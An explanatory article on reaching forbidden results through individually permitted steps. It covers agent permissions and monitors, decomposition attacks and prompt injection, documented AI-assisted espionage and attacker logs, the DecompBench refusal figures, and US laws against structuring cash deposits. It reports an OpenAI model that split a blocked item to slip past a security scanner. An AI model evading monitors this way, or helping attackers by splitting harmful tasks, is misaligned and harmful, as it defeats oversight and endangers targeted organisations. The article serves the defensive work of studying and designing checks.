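# Splitting a harmful action into permitted steps, and the checks that can catch it

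## What splitting is, and why a check on each step misses it

Splitting means reaching a forbidden result through a series of smaller actions, each of which the rules allow. Some bank customers do this by depositing a large sum of cash in pieces, each below the amount the bank must report. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which can carry out hundreds of small actions without a person reviewing any of them.

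An agent is a language model run in a loop and connected to tools such as a database, an email account or a shell that executes code. On each pass, the model reads the conversation so far and either writes text or calls a tool, whose output is added to the conversation for the next pass (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). A step is a single request or tool call, and a trajectory is the ordered record of all the steps in one piece of work.

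Companies restrict agents mainly with permissions and monitors. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a permission as a unit of policy that allows one specific operation or access, and stresses that it does not extend to the next operation. For example, permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to anyone. A monitor is a separate program or model that reads the agent's activity and can flag or block it. Both often work as per-step checks, which judge each step without considering the others. The permission systems that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer for agents can limit which tools or services an agent reaches, but according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), they do not test whether a call is safe given what the agent has already read and written.

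### A table of 50,000 customers

Suppose a company keeps 50,000 customer records in one table. Its support agent may read up to 200 records per call, because some ordinary jobs, such as finding everyone whose delivery is late, need that many. Company policy forbids copying the whole table, but the agent can do so by making 250 calls for 200 records each, starting each call where the last one ended. The check correctly applies its rule and allows every call, because each one stays within the 200-record limit.

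Designers of secure databases worked on this problem long before there were agents. Their standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified as a whole even though each entry is unclassified. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) explain in *Aggregation in Relational Databases* that releasing a limited part of an information resource often poses no risk, but releasing enough of it might. Al Khalil, Gabillon and Capolsini (2017), in *A Comprehensive View on Quantity Based Aggregation for Cadastral Databases*, turned this into a "k out of n" rule, under which a user may learn any k of the n items in a set but no more. They needed it for the land registry of French Polynesia, which wanted to let anyone click on a parcel of land and see its owner without letting anyone compile a list of the owners in a whole region.

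Choosing k is harder than it looks. Someone who forbids copying all 50,000 customer records presumably also objects to copying 49,999. In *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 survey for the US National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues describe an Army troop list that was classified as a whole, although each entry was unclassified. They found it difficult to get anyone to determine how many entries a person could collect before the collection became secret.

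A trajectory is a sequence of steps, t = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). A per-step check is a function c that takes one step and returns pass or fail. The policy the company cares about is a function P that takes the whole trajectory. Splitting is any case in which c(sᵢ) = pass for every i but P(t) = fail. Pramod and colleagues state the same condition for requests, that the pieces together accomplish the harmful goal but no piece does so alone.

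A cleverer c does not solve this problem. Each of the 250 calls requests different records, but a legitimate task might need any one of them, so a check that never blocks legitimate work has to allow each call. Because the check has no memory, it allows them in any number and any order. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week. The agent has to read the transaction history to learn the right recipient and amount, so even the tightest list of allowed tools that permits the refund must include both reading transactions and sending money. That list does not tie the payment to what the agent read. A rule that stores the result of the first call can be much stricter about the second.

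In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) defined eight classes of failure in which every action is permitted but the actions together break the overall policy. They then assessed which of these classes six published safeguards cover. Asking a person to approve each tool call covered none of the eight. The best safeguards, which track where data came from and what the agent has already disclosed, covered seven. The researchers based these scores on the published designs and did not run the safeguards' code.

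In a test with a live agent, the open model Qwen3-30B handled a calendar task 60 times under a limit on how much it could disclose in total. Every action passed its own check, yet the agent went over the limit in 22 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's declared purpose still let through 20 such runs out of 60. A guard that added up the disclosures let through none, and it blocked none of the 60 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never went over the limit under any guard, so how often the gap in per-action checks leads to harm depends a good deal on the model.

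### By amount and by function

The customer table is an example of splitting by amount, which divides one large quantity into many similar small ones. A gardener who moves a tonne of soil in twenty wheelbarrow loads innocently does the same. Anyone at the gate could weigh the loads and add them up.

Splitting by function divides a task into different pieces that have their effect only in combination. For example, someone planning a surprise party asks one friend to book a room, another to order a cake and a third to keep the guest of honour busy until eight. No friend can tell from their own errand what the plan is, and the errands can't be added into a total because they have no common unit.

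Ashby and colleagues made this distinction for databases, calling the first kind cardinal aggregation and the second data association. In their example of data association, a list of employees and a list of salaries may each be open, but the link between a particular employee and a particular salary is sensitive.

That example also shows why a running sum cannot catch splitting by function. Suppose a check gives each name lookup a weight a and each salary lookup a weight b, and raises an alarm when the total reaches T. Two name lookups are harmless, and so are two salary lookups, so 2a and 2b must both be less than T. Adding these inequalities and halving the result shows that a + b is also less than T. Looking up a name and its salary, the one harmful combination, therefore doesn't raise the alarm, whatever weights the designer picks.

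A check can still catch the pair if someone anticipated it and wrote a rule for it. This is feasible in a database with a fixed set of columns, and Ashby and colleagues considered data association the easier of the two problems to solve because a designer could label the sensitive links. An agent with a web browser and a code shell can combine steps in too many ways for a designer to list.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes the general case, in which a result needs several capabilities at once. If a forbidden result f requires both u₁ and u₂, an agent that holds only one of them can never reach f, but two agents that hold one each can reach it together. Certifying each part as safe therefore doesn't show that the whole is safe. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old, with precedents in logic programming and in decades of work on how attackers combine small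 privileges into large ones. Designers may find the paper's empirical result more useful. Of 900 trajectories from two public benchmarks of tool use, 42.6% contained at least one result that depended on several others jointly. Such combinations are common in ordinary work, so they are not in themselves a sign of harm.

A few leaks do not show up even in a complete trajectory. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but may not let the reason for a busy slot influence what it offers. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant proposes one time. In another, the slot is a confidential interview and the assistant proposes a different time. Either proposal is fine on its own, but the difference between them leaks information about the reason. They proved that a monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false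 alarm cannot detect any leak of this type. They also tested nine language models as judges on 30 such cases. Judging step by step, eight blocked none and the ninth blocked three, about as often as it blocked harmless cases. Given both runs side by side, eight judges caught all 30 and one caught 17.

### Who does the splitting

The most obvious source of splitting is a user who wants a harmful result and asks the agent for it through a series of innocent-looking requests. Researchers call this a decomposition attack.

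An outsider can also split a harmful action into permitted steps through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in the emails, web pages or files that an agent reads. These instructions can steer the agent as though they came from the user. The user may be honest and may never learn that anything happened.

Sometimes an agent splits an action without being asked to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports on an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When a security scanner blocked one of its actions, the model divided the blocked item into parts that the scanner did not recognise, and stated in its reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI paused access to the model after this and similar incidents. Before restoring access, it added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops.

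The last possibility is that nobody intends the result. A support agent might handle a few hundred tickets a day and save each customer record it opens to a shared folder to avoid repeating the lookup. After some months, the folder holds most of the customer table. No step was wrong, but anyone who breaks into the folder gets the data the policy was meant to protect.

A monitor that looks for bad intentions in the user's messages can at best catch the user. A limit on the total number of records read applies to all four cases because it doesn't depend on why the records were read.

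### False alarms, catches and AUC

Suppose a company runs a check on 100 harmless trajectories and 10 harmful ones, and it flags 5 of the harmless and 8 of the harmful. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless trajectories it flags, is 5%, and its recall, the share of harmful ones it flags, is 80%. In real use harmful trajectories are rare, so false alarms can far outnumber real catches. Among 10,000 harmless trajectories and 10 harmful ones, the same check would produce 500 false alarms and 8 real catches.

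Many monitors return a score, and the operator chooses the threshold that raises an alarm. AUC evaluates the scores without setting a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. If two harmful cases score 9 and 4, and three harmless ones score 2, 3 and 6, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 4 and 6. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

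In one test, per-step checks caught many split tasks but missed more than a check on the whole conversation did. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on 582 harmful tasks divided into innocuous requests and 583 harmless tasks. A monitor that judged only the agent's current message reached an AUC of 0.90 and a recall of 78% at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. When the same model read the whole conversation, it reached an AUC of 0.96 and a recall of 96% at the same false-positive limit.

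The per-step figure is high because many of these tasks contain a step that looks bad by itself. In one, the agent drafts an email to trick people out of their passwords and later mails the stolen data to the attacker. None of the 250 calls to the customer table looks bad by itself. The benchmark is also synthetic, with a single model writing every reply and tool output, and its designers warn that good results on it do not show that a monitor would withstand a deliberate adversary. Even on this benchmark, the per-step monitor's first alarm fell inside the harm window, between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal, in only a third of the harmful runs.

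### Why a lower limit does not help

The natural response to the customer table is to lower the limit of 200. In a made-up but plausible sample of 100 ordinary calls, 60 are for one record, 25 for two to ten, 10 for eleven to fifty, and 5 for more than fifty.

| Limit per call | Calls needed to copy the table | Ordinary calls blocked, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 250 | 0 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5 |
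| 10 | 5,000 | 15 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 40 |

The false-positive rate rises from 0 to 40%, but recall stays at zero because whoever is copying the table requests fewer records per call. Even at one record per call, an agent making one call a second can copy the whole table in under 14 hours.

Legitimate agents also learn to split their work. An honest job that needs 150 records must make three calls under a limit of 50, or fifteen under a limit of 10, so its traffic starts to resemble the traffic that the company wants to find. A lower limit does delay a harmful action, but the delay helps only if another check is keeping count.

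Only a limit of zero stops the copying. Ashby and colleagues faced the same trade-off with reports of faults in a communications network. A report of one broken circuit reveals little, but a list of all the broken circuits could show an adversary where to strike. Treating every report as sensitive would have protected the list, but they called this operationally impractical.

Asking a person to approve each step has a similar problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent asked users before running commands or changing files, and how over time users stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of these prompts and can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions in a day. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the 97% does not by itself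 prove carelessness. But in the customer table example, even a careful reviewer would approve call number 137, because it requests 200 records, which the rules allow.

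## Splitting in real attacks on AI systems, and its measured effect

Attackers were already splitting harmful tasks into permitted steps to get commercial AI systems to do them in 2025. The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected that September. Records of real attacks show how people use splitting, but they are a poor guide to how much it helps because they cover only attackers who were caught. The best measurement comes from a 2026 benchmark that gave agents the same harmful tasks whole and in pieces.

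### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, connected to standard security tools such as network scanners and password crackers.

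The attackers built a software framework around the agent. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, for separate instances of Anthropic's model Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the instance doing it lacked the wider context. The framework kept the record that linked the jobs, moved the attack from one phase to the next and combined results from many sessions.

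Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In a shorter announcement of the same findings, Anthropic puts human involvement at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from scouting to breaking in. In one example, a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human operator for 5 to 20 minutes. The operators had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

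Besides splitting the task, the attackers told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests. Anthropic's account does not separate the effect of this story from the effect of the splitting. The campaign therefore shows that splitting has featured in successful attacks, but not how much it contributed to their success.

The persistence of the activity eventually exposed the campaign. At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. (Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second and corrected this a day later.) A per-step check could not have used persistence or speed, because neither is visible in one scan of one server. These signs exposed the campaign only after the attackers had entered some networks, and a more patient group could make them weaker by working slowly.

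Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse, programs that label activity as harmful or harmless. It also began prototyping early detection of autonomous attacks and developing new methods for investigating large, distributed operations.

Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. The campaign's entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, also describes the operators breaking their attacks into separate tasks, but it is based on Anthropic's account and does not independently confirm it.

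A later study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), suggests why the campaign would have been hard to detect from the kinds of action involved. It covered 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, matching each account's actions to techniques in the MITRE catalogue and scoring its risk from 0 to 100. The espionage group scored 100. It had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk actors, so a monitor that counted techniques would have ranked it among these lower-risk actors. The group differed from them in using an AI agent to chain the techniques into one continuous operation. The score includes the harm an actor did, so the group's 100 partly reflects the campaign's success.

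Guru and colleagues also report that Anthropic has since begun blocking individual requests for some prohibited activity on its most capable models, and is developing signals for autonomous work that runs over many steps. The blocks check each step separately, so the signals address splitting more directly.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker its investigators looked at, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the operating model of the 2025 campaign. Some attackers downloaded public software that does much the same job as the framework.

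One case comes close to comparing whole and split requests from the same attacker. An Iranian developer of phishing pages and malware sometimes asked for malicious work openly, and Claude refused nine out of ten of those requests. Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer later split the work across smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split work, so the size of the difference is unknown.

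In another case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group divided the work so that no single session revealed its full intent. The safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the requests, and the group later test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

A third operation, run from Russia, used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses and to route them around European trade controls. It asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic calls these requests "individually mundane" and says this makes such procurement particularly hard to identify. The case resembles the 250 calls to the customer table in this respect.

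### Logs from attackers' own machines

When an AI company reconstructs an attack, it sees only the use of its own models. Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, published a study in August 2026 that looks at attacks from the attackers' side. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave a log of the user's prompts on the machine where they run. Talos collected such logs, along with instruction files and finished software, from machines that attackers had used. Nick Biasini of Talos told the news site Axios that the attackers had accidentally exposed this material online through security mistakes (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*).

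Talos found attackers who split risky work across several sessions and files, building a harmful program one component at a time. Axios reports that some also opened a new session partway through a task. The clearest example is Hephaestus, a toolkit that breaks into networks and keeps access to them without human involvement. Its makers defined 15 numbered playbooks, each for one stage of an attack, and more than a dozen agents with narrow roles. No agent had the full objective. In campaigns over several months, the operators compromised a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

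According to Cisco Talos, most attackers got past the models simply by claiming to have permission, although Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, credits splitting. A model that accepts an unverified claim of ownership might also have helped with the whole task at once, in which case splitting it made no difference. The logs contain no comparison that could show whether it did.

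The evidence also varies considerably between cases. For one pentester (someone who tests systems by attacking them, with or without permission), Talos had 64 sessions, in which the model issued more than 500 commands. For an attacker who harvested passwords from vulnerable websites, Talos had no conversations, only the instruction files written for the AI and the resulting tools and output. In a third case, attackers hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, but the recovered conversations do not directly connect the AI to the mining software.

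Some models did refuse, though not always in time. One user with little programming skill asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test their own network. The model objected increasingly strongly as the real targets became clear, but it had already provided the basic tool, and the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs. Another attacker, refused by one model, switched to a model without safety restrictions, which did the work. The company behind the first model would have no record of what happened after the refusal.

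The sample includes only attackers who exposed their own files, so it probably leaves out the most careful ones, who may split their work more thoroughly. It may also leave out people who gave up after a refusal at the start, since they would have had little to expose. The study therefore can't measure what share of attackers use splitting or how often it works. Anthropic's cases have a similar gap, since they include only operations the company detected, and it says it chose the most notable ones.

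### The same tasks, whole and split

An experiment can avoid these problems by choosing the tasks in advance and counting the failures along with the successes. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) did this with DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful office tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The tasks take place in a simulated company with a working database, file store, code repository and chat system, and they are split by function.

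The researchers gave each of seven agents every task in two forms. In the whole form, the agent received a single request describing the harmful result. In the split form, another language model had divided the task into three to nine subtasks, six on average, and the agent received them one at a time. The researchers cleared the conversation history after each subtask, as if a different account had sent each one. An agent could use its earlier work only through what it had left in the simulated company, such as a saved file or a changed database row.

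To decide whether an attack had succeeded, Kothamasu and colleagues wrote a list of conditions for each task, such as a particular row appearing in a database. They checked about three-quarters of these conditions with fixed rules and used a language model to judge, or help judge, the rest. A task counted as complete only if it met every condition. A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any of its subtasks.

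| Agent | Refused, whole (%) | Refused, split (%) | Completed, whole (%) | Completed, split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

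Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3 and 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5 to 16.6% of the split ones. Their full completion rate rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7 and 68.3%. The seventh, a small open model called Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused less than a quarter of the whole tasks, so splitting had fewer refusals to remove. Refusals fell even though an agent had about six chances to refuse each split task and only one to refuse a whole task.

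The same researchers split the tasks in an existing benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, and found a smaller effect. GPT-5-mini's refusal rate fell from 46.0% to 24.4%, and its completion rate rose from 32.6% to 48.5%. Agents refused the whole versions of these tasks much less often than those of the earlier tasks. Splitting therefore seems to help an attacker more when the whole request is more obviously harmful.

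### Refusal and ability

An attacker has no need to split a task if a model without safeguards can do all of it. The researchers tested this with a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) whose safety training had been removed. It refused none of the 253 whole tasks, but it failed to complete any of them and met only 5.9% of the conditions. The tasks were evidently too hard for a weak model, which gives an attacker a reason to want a stronger one and to get around its refusals.

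The control covers only one weak model, though. Qwen3-Coder-30B, which anyone can download, completed 15.7% of the tasks without any splitting. As unrestricted models improve, more attackers will be able to skip the splitting, as the attacker in the Talos logs did by changing models. Checks at an AI company can't detect that activity, but checks at the organisation under attack still can.

When agents failed to complete a split task, they had usually tried and made a mistake, most often by using a service incorrectly. Across the seven agents, refusals accounted for 2.8 to 32.1% of failures. In one example of a mistake, an agent misread a colleague's reply in one subtask and passed the wrong value on to all the later ones. When GPT-5-mini failed because of a mistake, its first one came in the last third of the sequence 57% of the time, by which point it had usually done much of the harmful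 work.

These failures offer little lasting protection. If the first six agents in the table had made no mistakes but refused just as often, they would have completed between 83% and 95% of the split tasks.

Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the lower completion rates of GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 to overthinking, which they saw when they read the trajectories, but the table suggests that refusals also contributed. GPT-5.6-sol's completion rate on split tasks was 20 percentage points lower than GPT-5-mini's, and additional refusals account for 11 of those points. Claude Opus 5's rate was 25 points lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's, and refusals account for 8 of those points. Some newer models may therefore be somewhat better at noticing harmful fragments, although they still miss most of them.

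Splitting also affects the completion figures in two ways, by reducing refusals and by giving the agent a plan. A whole task described only the result the attacker wanted, whereas the subtasks laid out how to reach it. GPT-5-mini refused about 88% of the whole tasks and completed none of the rest, but it completed 72% of the split tasks it did not refuse. The whole tasks it did not refuse may have been unusually difficult, but the plan probably helped too. The fall in refusals is therefore the cleaner measure of how splitting affects an agent's safeguards. Completions are more relevant to a company worried about actual damage, since a real attacker would also benefit from having a plan.

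### How far the figures carry over to real systems

The simulated office in DecompBench lacks many of the protections of a real one, such as employees who notice an odd change to an invoice and accountants who reconcile the books at the end of the month. These routine controls matter most against audit tampering and financial crime, which nearly half of the tasks involve. In this respect, the completion rates probably overstate what an attacker could achieve at a well-run company.

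The automated splitter, by contrast, could make the measured effect too low. It was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and it produced a fixed list of subtasks without seeing how the agent responded. A human attacker who met a refusal could divide the task differently or give the refused subtask to another model. The four larger agents were run only once each, although results for the three smaller ones varied little over three runs.

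The most important limit for anyone designing checks is that no external monitor watched the agents. DecompBench tested whether an agent with no memory of earlier subtasks would itself refuse, so its results do not show how a monitor that keeps a user's history would perform. Clearing the conversations also left some traces, because the agents passed their work along through files and database rows. The company could use its own logs to connect steps that did not appear together in any single conversation.

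The study includes a small test of per-step checks. To confirm that the subtasks looked harmless, the researchers showed all 1,522 of them, one at a time and without context, to three guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or harmful. The guards labelled 96.5 to 97.3% of the subtasks harmless, so each flagged roughly 41 to 53. Even if every flagged subtask came from a different task, the most sensitive guard would have flagged only about 53 of the 253 tasks, or 21%.

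That is far below the 78% recall of the per-step monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested, but many of their tasks included a step that looked bad by itself, and DecompBench was designed to exclude such steps. The DecompBench evaluation did not include ordinary office requests, so the guards' false-positive rate is unknown. If the guards also flag 3% of harmless requests, their alarms do not help distinguish the split tasks from harmless ones.

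## How banks add up split cash deposits

A bank teller who accepts a $9,000 cash deposit has as little information as the guard models that judged one office subtask at a time. The deposit is legal, and only the customer's other deposits could show that it is part of something larger. US law addresses this in three ways. Banks add up each person's cash over a business day, criminal law forbids splitting cash to avoid a report, and banks must report suspected splitting.

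### The $10,000 report

A US bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The report identifies the person who handled the cash and anyone that person was acting for. The bank sends it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which keeps a database that investigators can search. Filing a report does not accuse the customer of anything or stop the transaction.

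Congress created the reporting system in the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 but let the Treasury set the cash amount that triggers a report. The Treasury chose $10,000 in 1972. It has never adjusted this threshold for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. With that adjustment, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. The American Bankers Association, the industry's lobby group, wants it raised to at least $30,000.

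The general limit was still $10,000 in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Aggregation*, the government's online text of the rule. Some businesses near the Mexican border have had to report much smaller sums. Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025) describes temporary orders for money services businesses, such as those that cash cheques or send transfers. An order in March 2025 covered cash transactions above $200, and its successor that September raised the figure to $1,000. Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026) reports that certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico must now report transactions from $1,000 through $10,000. A federal appeals court upheld an injunction against one such order, according to the headline of The Identity Project's *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction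 reporting order* (2026).

### Adding up a day's cash

A limit on single transactions is easy to avoid, so in 1987 the Treasury required banks to add transactions together. Under this aggregation rule, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The total includes transactions at all of the bank's US branches.

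For each person, a bank separately totals the cash paid in and the cash taken out during a business day. It must file a report if either total exceeds $10,000, so a $6,000 deposit and a $6,000 withdrawal on the same day require no report. Deposits made at night, or over a weekend or holiday, count towards the next business day. If a customer leaves $6,000 in the night safe on Saturday and deposits another $6,000 on Monday, Monday's total is $12,000.

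The words "by or on behalf of" mean that the bank needs one total for whoever makes the deposits and another for whoever they are made for. If three employees each deposit $4,000 for the same restaurant, the restaurant's total is $12,000. If one courier deposits $6,000 for each of two restaurants, the courier's total is $12,000, although each restaurant's is only $6,000.

These totals depend on the bank knowing who brought the cash, and banks disagree about when they have to find out. Some banks that GAO interviewed recorded the person's identity for every transaction, and others did so starting at a low amount such as $500. Three large banks did so only for transactions above $10,000. A bank with that $10,000 threshold can still add up the deposits into one account, but it may miss a courier who makes $6,000 deposits into several customers' accounts.

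A bank can also combine too many transactions in one report. One large bank told GAO about reports that covered more than 750 parties. Some law enforcement officials said such reports can combine unrelated transactions, which makes it hard to trace the money.

### Forbidding the splitting itself

The aggregation rule sets what banks must report but doesn't restrict how customers deposit their money. In the 1980s, several federal appeals courts held that splitting cash to avoid a report was not a crime, according to *Structuring*, a section of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors. Congress made it a crime in 1986.

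The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure a transaction, or to try or help to do so, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to ten if the person is also breaking another law, or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

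Unlike the aggregation rule, the structuring offence covers cash in any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). A customer can commit it without depositing more than $10,000 at any one bank in a day, even if the money is lawful. Because the offence depends on the customer's purpose, someone else could legally make the same series of deposits.

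### Reporting a suspicion

A bank can only infer a customer's purpose from signs. In 1992, Congress authorised the Treasury to require suspicious activity reports. A bank must file one when transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade a reporting requirement. It generally has 30 days to file after first noticing the facts that prompt the report.

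*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, gives the example of a teller who remembers a customer taking back some cash when the amount exceeded $10,000. That behaviour is hard to explain unless the customer wanted to avoid the report, so it is a stronger sign than a run of deposits just below the limit, which has many more possible explanations.

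### Five deposits of $9,000

Suppose a customer splits $45,000 in cash into five $9,000 deposits to one account. If the bank checked each deposit separately, all five would pass.

If the customer makes all five deposits on one business day, the total reaches $18,000 with the second deposit and $45,000 with the last. The bank must therefore file a currency transaction report, even if the customer used five different branches. Prosecutors call this "imperfect structuring". The customer usually doesn't know that the bank has filed a report. Splitting the money to avoid the report is still a crime, because the offence includes unsuccessful attempts.

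If the customer instead makes one deposit each day from Monday to Friday, no day's total exceeds $9,000. The aggregation rule then requires no report, and only the other two measures can apply.

| Measure | Five deposits in one day | One deposit a day for five business days |
|---|---|---|
| Check on each deposit | No report | No report |
| Aggregation rule | Report of $45,000 | No report |
| Structuring offence | Applies if the purpose was to avoid a report | Applies if the purpose was to avoid a report |
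| Suspicious activity report | Required if the bank has reason to suspect that purpose | Required if the bank has reason to suspect that purpose |

Suppose a shop takes $9,000 in cash every day and banks it each evening. The shop has done nothing wrong, but its deposits are identical to those of the customer who splits $45,000 over a week, so adding up cash over a week would not distinguish them. A weekly limit of $10,000 would also produce a report on every business that banks more than $2,000 a day in cash.

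### What Ratzlaf knew

The law's reliance on purpose caused trouble in the case of Waldemar Ratzlaf, who lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino in October 1988. The casino gave him a week to pay. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), he returned with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino had to report any cash payment above $10,000. But it would accept a cashier's cheque without a report, and it lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks.

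The banks had to report large cash transactions too, so Ratzlaf bought cheques for $9,500 each at different banks and paid off $76,000 of the debt with them. The aggregation rule could not catch this, because each bank added up only its own transactions. The government did not allege that the cash came from crime.

A jury convicted Ratzlaf of structuring. The trial judge had told the jurors that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew of the banks' duty to report and tried to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was illegal. The Supreme Court reversed, five votes to four. The penalties then applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law, and the majority held that this required proof that the defendant knew structuring was unlawful.

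The majority reasoned that people don't always split cash for bad reasons. A shopkeeper might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might split deposits for fear that a bank's report would attract burglars. The law also allowed splitting in other settings. Many people gave $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day to stay within the yearly limit on untaxed gifts. A debtor could lawfully avoid an 1862 tax on cheques of $20 or more by writing two cheques for $10.

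The four dissenting judges thought the comparison was too generous. They argued that someone who divides tens of thousands of dollars to get around a bank's duty to report already knows that the law regulates such transactions, and that ignorance of the law is not normally a defence.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the decision forced prosecutors to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence of whether defendants knew that structuring was illegal. People already convicted began to challenge their convictions. Congress responded within nine months by removing the wilfulness requirement from the offence. Since September 1994, prosecutors have had to prove that the defendant structured transactions, knew of the bank's duty to report and intended to evade it.

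The shopkeeper who fears an audit is therefore now committing a crime, but a shopkeeper commits no crime if she makes the same deposits because her insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash.

### Seizures from lawful businesses

The government could also take money without convicting anyone, through civil forfeiture. Agents could seize the money only after a judge found probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to think the owner had structured it. To keep it, the government had to show only that a violation was more likely than not.

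TIGTA reviewed a random sample of such seizures by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. The auditors could determine the source and use of the money in 278 cases. In 252 of them (91%), they found no evidence that the money came from crime or was involved in any illegal activity other than the alleged structuring. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of these 252. In the remaining 231, the government took and kept $17.1 million. Most of the owners were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations.

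The agents relied mainly on patterns of transactions. TIGTA examined documents from 235 cases. The documents listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 in 89% of the cases and transactions on consecutive days in 86%. But in 29% they also listed transactions above $10,000, which suggests that these customers were not always trying to avoid a report. The documents included evidence from a pre-seizure interview with the owner in only 3% of the cases.

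Most interviews took place afterwards, often on the same day. In 54 of the 229 interviews TIGTA reviewed, owners gave reasonable explanations, such as insurance limits or withdrawals to buy stock. In 43 of those 54, the auditors found no evidence that agents had considered the explanation.

The patterns were still fairly good evidence of structuring itself. In 141 of the 229 interviews, or 62%, the owner knew that larger cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted deliberately staying below $10,000. Many of these owners had probably broken the law as Congress rewrote it in 1994, even though their money came from lawful sources.

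The patterns were much worse evidence of the crimes that the reporting system is meant to expose. Even counting tax violations, investigators established another offence in only 47 of the 278 cases, or 17%. The true share could be higher, because some prosecutors favoured quick seizures and settlements over longer investigations. The sample also covers only cases that ended in a seizure, so it can't show how often all suspicious activity reports lead investigators to a crime.

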